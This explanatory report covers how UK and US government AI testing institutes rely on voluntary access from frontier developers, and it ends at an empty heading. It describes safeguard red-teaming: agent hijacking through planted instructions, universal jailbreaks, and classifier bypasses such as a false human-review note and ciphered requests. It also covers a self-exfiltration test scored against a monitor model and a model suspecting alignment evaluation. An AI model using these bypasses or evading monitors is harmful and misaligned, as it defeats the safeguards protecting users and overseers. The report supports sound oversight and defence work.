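# How government AI testing institutes depend on access that developers grant voluntarily

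## Which government bodies test frontier AI models, and why do they need permission?

Government AI testing institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone make a chemical weapon, and for weaknesses in the protections that developers build around them. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both often test models before release, but neither has the legal power to demand access. Their access depends on what frontier developers, the companies that build models at or near the highest level of capability, choose to give them. This access is voluntary, meaning that a developer can withhold it without legal penalty.

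### What it takes to test a model

A frontier model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training until the model performs well. The developer saves versions along the way, called checkpoints. Several checkpoints may exist in the weeks before a release, and they can behave differently, so it matters which one a tester gets.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it, train it further or remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Weights are also expensive to produce and easy to copy. Most frontier developers therefore keep them on servers they own or rent, and sell only the use of the model. Customers send requests to those servers and receive the model's answers. After release, a government tester can buy this access like any other customer, on the developer's terms and with the public protections switched on. Before release,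 access is not for sale, so the tester needs the developer to open a private connection to the model on its servers or hand over a copy of the weights.

Government bodies would not need permission if a law obliged developers to give access, with penalties for refusal, or if developers published a model's weights, so that anyone with enough hardware could download and test it. CAISI needed no agreement to assess GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. But the strongest models are usually closed. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed ones released four to seven months earlier, so a tester limited to open-weight models would be months behind the latest abilities.

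Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before the developer releases it to customers or the public. Safeguards are measures meant to stop harmful use: training the model to refuse, filtering out certain requests or answers, and checking who holds an account. When a developer releases a model, it reports its tests in a document called a system card.

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. A model that fails a task when asked once in plain words may succeed with better tools, many attempts or further training. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, staff can quickly run automated tests on a model before release, but these often miss the upper limit of what the model can do. The institute therefore also has specialists in cybersecurity and AI probe the model together, which it considers a better imitation of how a sophisticated attacker would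 work. This probing takes expert time as well as access to the model.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government established AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that a public tester was needed because developers' own safety research followed no common standard of quality or consistency, and because governments could not write good rules for a technology they understood poorly. It also argued that only governments could run tests that bear on national security, since these require very sensitive knowledge. This last argument is the hardest to answer, and it also explains why the arrangement is so awkward, since a proper test requires both secrets held by the state and a model held by the company.

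The institute's name changed in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the responsible Secretary of State, told the chair of a House of Commons committee that "Security" better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

AISI's research agenda lists six areas of risk:

- cyber misuse
- "dual-use" science, meaning scientific skill that could serve harmful as well as good ends
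- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems that escape human oversight
- effects on society as AI spreads
- manipulation of people

For cyber misuse, the institute had built more than 80 automated evaluations when it wrote the agenda. For criminal misuse, it worked with other parts of government to develop a set of requests for help with crimes, then reworded them many times to enlarge the set. It ran the requests on a range of models and had a language model grade each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The institute acknowledged that this test covered only text and only single exchanges, and measured only whether a model complied. For autonomous systems, it built 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one of them, the model has to smuggle out a set of weights while doing a legitimate job, without being noticed by a second model acting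 as judge.

AISI is large for a body of its kind, and calls itself the world's largest government team devoted to AI safety and security research. AISI has been a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose annual report (DSIT, 2026) states that the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported £240 million for the institute in the 2025 settlement, a sum that covers several years.

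AISI's place in government is changing. In July 2026 the new government of Andy Burnham began a reorganisation, set out in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), and decided to disband DSIT. A minister told the House of Lords that AISI would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*. The move brings the institute closer to the prime minister, which may help when it needs political backing. But in the same debate Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the Lords, said that such a reorganisation takes twelve months, about three generations of frontier models, and asked for assurance that the institute would keep up its momentum.

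None of these changes gave AISI any power over developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute relies on the companies' goodwill and that only legislation could change that. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers, and in October a member of the Lords asked about binding regulatory functions. Clark (2025) and Lloyd (2025), the ministers who replied, committed to neither. In answers both titled *AI Security Institute*, they said that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", meaning by the existing regulator of the field in which the system is used. Narayan (2025) was also asked in October about making pre-deployment testing mandatory, and replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that AISI does its testing "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers".

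The point-of-use principle works well enough for an AI system that reads medical scans or screens loan applications, because regulators already oversee those fields. It is a poor fit for an unreleased general-purpose model, because nobody outside the company uses the model yet and the dangers that AISI looks for, such as help with a cyberattack, do not belong to any one sector. The government has partly allowed for this. Lloyd acknowledged that the most advanced systems pose distinct risks. In a later answer, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) gave AISI the role of building evidence about risks to inform government decisions, assessing safeguards with companies and suggesting improvements. That role lets AISI advise developers and warn ministers, but not issue orders.

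AISI also cannot stop a release after it finds a problem. In June 2026 a member of the Lords complained that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their public launch, and that the company had released them anyway. The speaker called voluntary cooperation "wholly insufficient at this level of capability", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, and asked for legislation. Parliament could grant a power to obtain models without granting a power to block their release.

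### The US center and its rivals in Washington

The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

By late November 2026, NIST was using a third name for the center, CAISSI (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), which appears in its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The change probably followed from an order President Trump signed on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order as the start of an "era of Super Intelligence", and Compton (2026),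 in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that the government would prefer the new term in official documents. CAISI remains the more useful name because the center's agreements with developers and most of its published evaluations date from before the change.

Its mission is broader than AISI's and more openly commercial. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main US government contact for testing. Staff are to evaluate models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to look for hidden backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems. They are also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and to help secure US dominance of international standards. This mission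 gives the institute reasons beyond access to models to stay on good terms with American developers.

The center's size is hard to judge because NIST's description gives no staff number or budget, but its output gives some indication. MeriTalk, a news service on government technology, reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, by the time it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* presented the new agreements as expanded collaborations. CAISI's evaluation count is not directly comparable with AISI's 30 models, since one model can go through several evaluations.

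CAISI's legal position is much like AISI's. Its mission is to "establish voluntary agreements" with developers and lead unclassified evaluations. That mission gives it no power to require a company to supply a model.

A second American route to unreleased models opened in June 2026, and CAISI does not run it. In Executive Order 14409, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump told several departments to build a classified process, within 60 days, for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the protection of secret government systems, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The departments must also design a voluntary framework with developers, which works roughly as follows:

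1. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government can together choose those partners, who receive early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

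The order gives NIST's director only a consulting role in this and does not mention CAISI. It also rules out any reading that would create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so a developer that declines does not formally break any rule.

It is less clear whether a developer is free to decline in practice. As of mid-October the administration had not published the framework, which Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called a "de facto AI model licensing system". Conner said it was unknown which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to AISI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that under the order the NSA director both sets the threshold and judges which models cross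 it, with no outside check on errors. It proposed that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors. Both criticisms are hard to test because the details of the process are largely secret. But they show that "voluntary" describes the legal position and may reveal little about the pressure on a company that has to deal with the same government on many other matters.

### Other countries

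Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries, including France and Japan, with bodies modelled on AISI, and note that many had British help setting them up. Most such institutes are in the same legal position as the British one. The main exception is the European Union, where the AI Act gives the European Commission, through its AI Office, legal power to evaluate general-purpose models and fine companies that do not comply.

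## What have developers agreed to?

Outside the European Union, a testing institute's access to an unreleased model depends on what the developer has promised. Since the summer of 2023, developers have made such promises in summit statements, memoranda, research agreements and a one-page accord that six of them signed with President Trump in September 2026. Most of the published texts commit developers to giving government testers very little access. Most of the agreements that do seem to provide early access are unpublished, so outsiders know about them only through announcements.

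### Contracts, memoranda and pledges

A contract is a promise that a court will enforce. If a developer signed a contract to deliver a model to AISI 30 days before release and missed the deadline, the government could sue for damages or ask a court to order delivery. To decide whether a promise is a contract, English and American courts look for signs that the parties meant to bind themselves, and generally for an exchange in which each side gives something.

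A memorandum of understanding is usually a written record of what two parties plan to do together. Most state that they create no legal obligations, so either party can withdraw with little consequence beyond embarrassment. But a document titled "memorandum" can also include binding clauses, often on confidentiality, and only its text can establish whether any of it is binding.

A public pledge has no second party who could enforce it, but it may still have some legal effect. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has used that power against companies that broke their own published privacy policies. In principle it could treat a broken AI safety pledge the same way, but it would first have to show that the company had broken the pledge, which is hard when the wording is vague. A useful test of either a pledge or a memorandum is therefore what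 a company could do without breaking it.

### The early pledges

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the first promise at London Tech Week in June 2023, saying that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to models for research and safety purposes. The companies signed no published text. Because the wording was "early or priority", a company could keep the promise by giving British researchers priority access to a model that was already on sale.

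Fifteen companies have voluntarily promised the White House that they will test their AI systems internally and externally before release. President Biden brought the first seven to Washington in July 2023. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability, according to *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump.

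In the full text, which the White House published, the companies commit to "internal and external red-teaming", meaning attempts by testers to make a model misbehave or help with something dangerous. The text doesn't require the external testers to work for a government. A company could choose a contractor, decide what the contractor looked at, and release the model whatever the result. The companies promised only to "work toward" sharing information about dangerous abilities with each other and with governments, so a company could keep that promise for years without sharing any. The commitments also covered only models more powerful than any on the market at the time. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. Congress has passed no such law for frontier models, so the commitments may formally still be in effect.

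A group of governments and companies discussed testing on the second day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the British chair published a statement of what they had agreed. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The participants recognised that governments and developers both have "a crucial role to play" in testing the next generation of models, before and after release. This went further than the July commitments because it gave governments a part in the testing itself. But the statement was the chair's record of a discussion. It named no models and set no date for handing one over, and the participants recognised governments' role without promising them anything. A developer could have never given AISI a model before release without breaking any term of the statement. Ministers and journalists later described Bletchley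 as a deal on early access, which overstates what the participants agreed.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the next summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu AI of China. The British government published the text. Each company's main promise is to publish a safety framework setting out which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do about them. The wording on outside testing is much weaker. Companies' risk assessments "should" consider results from external evaluations "as appropriate". Companies also agreed to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models, so a company could keep this promise by stating that no government does.

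Read literally, the Seoul text, which Britain helped to negotiate, lets the US government decide whether Britain's AISI is a suitable tester of American models. The text lists companies' "home governments" among the possible external evaluators, and a footnote defines a home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters. For OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, that country is the United States. AISI can qualify only as one of the other bodies that home governments consider appropriate.

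### The American memoranda of 2024

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. These were the first written arrangements between an American testing institute and individual developers about specific access. According to NIST's announcement, each memorandum "establishes the framework" for the institute to receive major new models "prior to and following their public release". The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

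NIST published the announcement but not the memoranda, so the exact terms are not public. Going by the announcement, a developer would have had considerable discretion. It presumably had a say in which of its models counted as "major", and might have treated an important update as a minor one. It could have met a commitment to give access prior to release by giving access the day before launch. NIST mentioned no duty to wait for the institute's findings or act on its feedback. The memoranda may have been stricter than the announcement on some points. They may also have been looser, since agencies tend to present their agreements favourably.

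CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. A fixed-term contract would normally protect both sides from this, although they could still agree to change it.

### The British memoranda

The British government signed its own memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. All three are public and voluntary. They mainly cover subjects such as using AI in public services, building data centres and helping scientists, and only a small part concerns testing. Anthropic said it would continue its "close collaboration" with AISI on evaluating abilities and identifying security risks. OpenAI agreed to share technical information with the institute.

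These passages presuppose a working relationship between the company and AISI but do not set its terms, such as how many days before release AISI should receive a model or which version it should get. Anthropic could withhold its next model and still be collaborating if it shared an evaluation method with AISI. The mixture of subjects also puts the government in an awkward position, because a minister who wants a company to build data centres in Britain and supply public services is unlikely to complain loudly that it sent AISI a model late.

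AISI itself signed a further memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, this one on research. Google DeepMind said it would share "our proprietary models, data and ideas" with the institute, publish joint reports and hold technical discussions. The planned research covers ways to monitor the reasoning that models write before they answer, how models affect people's feelings and wellbeing, and simulations of how AI could affect the economy.

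The announced terms of Google DeepMind's research memorandum with AISI don't require the company to share new models before release, although the memorandum mentions access to models outright and so looks like a stronger promise than the other British ones. Google DeepMind could supply an older model for every joint project and still comply. Last year's model may be good enough for studying how well a model's reasoning can be monitored, which takes a capable model and perhaps some of its internal data. But if AISI is to warn ministers about a model that goes on sale next month, it needs access to that model. In practice, research ties probably do make testing easier, because engineers on both sides get to know each other and have already set up secure connections.

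### CAISI's agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Counting its renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, it then had agreements with five of the largest American developers. NIST said the new terms reflected the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy. NIST did not publish the text of the old or new agreements, so outsiders cannot tell what Anthropic and OpenAI gained or gave up.

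The terms of the agreements have to be inferred from the announcement, whose wording leaves unclear what developers must do. "CAISI will conduct pre-deployment evaluations" describes what CAISI will do, but leaves open whether a company must supply every new model or only those it chooses. The agreements "enable" evaluation before a model is publicly available and "support" testing in classified environments. Developers "frequently provide" models with reduced or removed safeguards, which describes usual practice and doesn't indicate that the agreements require it. Evaluators from other parts of government "may participate".

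On this evidence, a company could hold back one model, or supply it with all its safeguards on, without clearly breaching anything. It could also end the arrangement, although the text may require notice. NIST presents this looseness as an advantage, saying the drafters left the flexibility needed to respond quickly to advances in AI. The argument has some merit, because a contract from early 2025 that listed specific tests and model versions would have been badly out of date by 2026. But an agreement could leave the tests flexible and still require the company to supply its models, and the announcement mentions no such requirement.

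It is unclear whether the agreements are legally binding. The word "agreement" is not enough to tell, because NIST also used it in 2024 for its memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Some research agreements between federal laboratories and companies do contain enforceable terms, typically about who owns inventions and what each side must keep secret. Such terms would protect a company's secrets once it had shared a model, but would not necessarily oblige it to share one.

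### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 opened the second American route to unreleased models, but no developer signed it. An executive order is an instruction from the president to government agencies, and it can put a duty on a private company only where a law already gives the president that power. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accordingly describes the order as directing agencies to protect government systems against AI-enabled risks and to work with the private sector on AI security.

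The Treasury secretary and the directors of the NSA and of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, develop the order's secret tests. Before designating a "covered frontier model", the NSA director must consult a group that includes the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and officials from the Department of War, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The threshold for designation is based only on hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would apparently not meet the threshold, although CAISI's agreements might still cover it.

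The order's requests of developers are substantial but mildly worded. According to the summary in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, developers "may engage" the government about a model. The order sets a maximum of 30 days for early access, so a developer that offered three days would still comply with the wording. A developer that never asked the government about its model would not breach the order either.

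Its predecessor, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on returning to office, was partly compulsory. It required developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to notify the government before training and to share their safety test results with the Commerce Department. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* points out that it did not encourage developers to hand over the models themselves before selling them. Under Trump's order, the government asks developers to provide the models voluntarily. If developers provide it, a model is more useful to a testing institute than notices and reported results, because a tester can check a developer's results only by running the model.

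The clause against mandatory licensing only stops an agency from citing this part of the order as its authority for a licensing system. Congress could still create such a system, as could the president if another law allowed it. The clause also doesn't prevent pressure that stops short of a formal requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) raises the possibility that the government could use the early-access timetable to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions from developers.

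In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House and agreed to the proposed voluntary framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The government does not plan to publish it. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that companies "may choose to participate", so agreeing to the framework perhaps did not commit a company to submitting any particular model.

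### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump posted as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Leaders from Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch but did not sign, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

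The text runs to fewer than 400 words and asks each company for four layers of control. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes it at length:

1. The company will "implement robust internal controls" over its models' abilities and behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that models do not break into other systems.
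2. It will "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and to fix problems.
3. It will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls are working.
4. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports.

A company could keep every term of the accord while refusing CAISI and AISI any access to its models. It could perhaps name CAISI as its outside evaluator, but it could also hire a private firm. The evaluator's task is to assess the company's controls, and an auditor could do much of that from records and interviews without running the model.

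Trump called the accord "morally binding". New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) notes that it includes no mechanism for holding a company liable. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer quoted there, asked who would punish a company that broke the accord, but also said that voluntary codes of this kind "cannot simply be brushed aside". Both remarks seem right, because even without such a mechanism, a court deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care might well look at a standard the company had publicly accepted.

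The signatories also left room for turning the steps into law "over time". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path toward self-regulation. Others doubted that it added much. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking or had already promised some of the steps.

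The accord had no deadlines until December, when the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by that date. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

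In October the president's Super Intelligence Task Force told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies. However, a requirement to report incidents does not give testers access to the models.

### Meta's position

A developer's signature on a pledge is weak evidence that it gives government institutes access to its models. Meta joined the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024, but it was not among the five developers with CAISI agreements in May 2026. For years the lack of an agreement mattered less because Meta published the weights of its main Llama models, which let anyone test them after release, though not before.

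Meta attended the August meeting where companies agreed to the government's framework, and in September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the accord and circulated it to other companies. Microsoft, by contrast, signed with CAISI in May but did not join the accord. Because the August framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether Meta has agreed to anything as specific as the other developers' arrangements with CAISI.

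### Agreements beyond Britain and the United States

Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with Japan's AI Safety Institute in October 2025 to work together on methods of evaluating AI. As with the British research memorandum, cooperation on methods does not by itself give the institute a right to access each new model.

In September 2026, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models. Britain and the United States did not sign that call. On 9 November, Britain joined the milder Paris Declaration, along with eight other countries and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list of signatories in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) does not include Google, Meta, xAI or the United States.

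All the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this applies only where such a standard exists. In their own paragraph, the developers make a softer commitment to support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The second condition means that a developer with no arrangement with AISI can keep this commitment without making one.

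The table compares the main instruments. Where a text is unpublished, the last column relies on the government's announcement.

| Instrument | Developers | Promise about access | Legal force | Text public? | What a company could do without clear breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven, later fifteen | External testing before release | Public pledge | Yes | Use only private testers |
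| Bletchley statement, November 2023 | Companies at the testing session | Governments have a role in testing | Chair's statement | Yes | Give no model before release |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen at launch | Explain how, "if at all", governments take part | Public pledge | Yes | State that none do |
| US memoranda, August 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Framework for access to major new models before and after release | Memoranda; exact force unclear | No | Give access a day before launch |
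| UK memoranda, 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Collaboration and information sharing with AISI | Voluntary | Yes | Withhold a particular model |
| AISI research memorandum, December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Models, data and ideas for research | Memorandum | Known from announcement | Share only older models |
| CAISI agreements, May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI; renegotiated with Anthropic, OpenAI | CAISI "will conduct" pre-deployment evaluations | Unclear | No | Possibly hold back a model or keep its safeguards on |
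| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | None signed | Up to 30 days' access to covered models | Binds agencies only | Order yes, framework no | Decline to take part |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | An external auditor or evaluator checks controls | "Morally binding" pledge | Yes | Refuse all government testers |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Nine, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | Support independent evaluation "where appropriate" | Public pledge | Yes | Judge an evaluation inappropriate |

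## How deep does the access go?

AISI and CAISI have had more access than a customer gets, including to models with the safeguards removed, filters still in development and internal documents on how the protections work. In their published accounts, the companies do not mention either institute training a closed model further or examining its weights. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, deeper access than the companies describe giving either institute in those accounts.

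"Access" can mean at least eight things, listed here from roughly the shallowest to the deepest:

1. the public product
2. an early connection to the finished model
3. a safeguards-off version
4. the model's written reasoning
5. the right to train the model further
6. the weights, and the model's internal activity as it works
7. documents on training data, internal use and security
8. a place for the tester's staff inside the company

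A developer can grant one of these kinds of access without the ones before it, and one kind rarely makes up for the lack of another. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. Testers who have the full training data but can only put questions to the model will struggle to find one.

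### Using the model from outside

A tester using the public product can find out whether an ordinary customer could get dangerous help from it. Providing this access takes the developer almost no effort, but the results are hard to interpret. If the model declines to explain how to grow a pathogen, the tester can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safeguards blocked the answer. Request limits can also leave too few answers for reliable statistics, and a tester who keeps asking about weapons may lose the account.

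Early access lets the tester do the same things before launch, when the developer can still fix a problem or postpone the release. The tester usually works through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. The developer risks a leak about an unannounced product, and its engineers have to support the connection at a busy time. CAISI had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and both institutes tested safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release.

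When METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before the model's release in June, it had little more than API access (METR, 2026). The model solved some of METR's 38 selected tasks, drawn from its hardest software tasks, that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. METR relied partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic, and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Deeper access would not have fully solved this problem, because METR also needed harder tasks.

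A safeguards-off version lets a tester measure what information a model can provide, including what its safeguards would normally block. This matters because someone may later find a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets around them. Refusal training changes the weights, so the developer has to supply a different version of the model, often called "helpful-only". Filters work outside the model, and the developer can switch them off for one tester. A tester who can control both kinds of protection can also find out which one stops a given attack. The developer risks giving a dishonest tester, or a thief with the tester's password, a model that helps with almost anything. OpenAI has given AISI safeguards-off versions, and Anthropic has given them to government testers without specifying which institute received what.

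Current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and customers often see only a summary or none of it. A tester who can read the full reasoning has a better chance of telling whether a model can't do a task or is declining or holding back. Developers guard this text partly because a competitor could use it to train its own model. In the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Meta gave this private tester deep access when it had no announced agreement with CAISI.

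There is less public evidence about how much access government institutes get. AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. AISI almost certainly needed to see at least some of the model's reasoning to count these cases, since the model might not mention such a suspicion in its answer. The figure does not show whether AISI could see all of the reasoning or which safeguards were on.

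### What the institutes received and found in 2025

The most detailed accounts of government access come from the developers. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with the two institutes. UK AISI and NIST (2025) confirmed the collaboration and referred readers to the companies' posts, so the companies chose which details to publish.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work with CAISI on ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer and use websites on a customer's behalf. CAISI used its early access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws that, in some circumstances, could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the customer on other websites where the customer had logged in.

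CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, and the attack worked about half the time. The testers used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI did some of this testing on a product that was already public, which suggests that skill and some knowledge of the design can matter as much as deep access to the model.

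AISI went deeper into OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. Between May and August 2025, it tested the safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, with meetings about once a week. OpenAI supplied:

- prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public
- helpful-only versions of its models
- its internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger
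- the option of having some protections switched off, including the system that bans accounts

The reasoning in this list came from the monitoring models, and OpenAI did not mention giving AISI GPT-5's raw reasoning. The monitors' reasoning was still valuable because it let testers see why a monitor had missed or caught an attack and adjust their next attempt.

AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that get a model to answer almost any forbidden request on a subject. It wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which described ways to get harmful inputs or outputs past the moderation system. OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its filters. According to OpenAI, AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and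 set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost the account in the process.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that detect attempts to bypass a model's protections. Anthropic supplied several early versions of the filters, along with models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. It also shared descriptions of the safeguards' design, lists of known weaknesses and detailed rules on what the filters should block.

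Anthropic also let the testers see the classifiers' scores, not only whether a request was blocked. With the scores, a tester could see when a new wording was still blocked but closer to passing, keep it and try another small change. The testers then built automated systems that improved attacks step by step, and one of these turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one.

Some weaknesses were surprisingly simple. A false note claiming that a human had already reviewed the material could get it past the classifier. Other attacks disguised requests with ciphers or scattered fragments of harmful text through a harmless passage. Anthropic patched the false-review flaw and improved its detection of coded requests. After one universal jailbreak, it redesigned the safeguards to address the whole class of attack. When it published its account, it was still using the automatically developed jailbreak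 to improve them.

Both accounts are good evidence that deep access helped the institutes find faults and that the developers repaired many of them. They are weaker evidence about access in general, because they mostly concern safeguards. A company has an obvious interest in free expert help with its filters, but less reason to help an outsider show that its next model is dangerous.

### Safeguards-off and classified testing in 2026

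Less is public about the American agreements of May 2026. NIST did not name the models that CAISI has received with reduced safeguards, or say which of the five developers supplied them. In September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported on a lawsuit against federal agencies, which had disclosed very little about how they test frontier models.

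The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where testers can use secret information about weapons or hacking without showing it to most of the developer's staff. Classified networks are usually separate from the internet, so the model has to run on computers inside them. This probably means the developer or its cloud provider installs a copy of the weights there. However, the system might only let testers send requests to the model, not inspect or alter its weights. Classified testing therefore gives testers more secrecy but may not give them deeper access to the model.

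### Training the model and looking inside it

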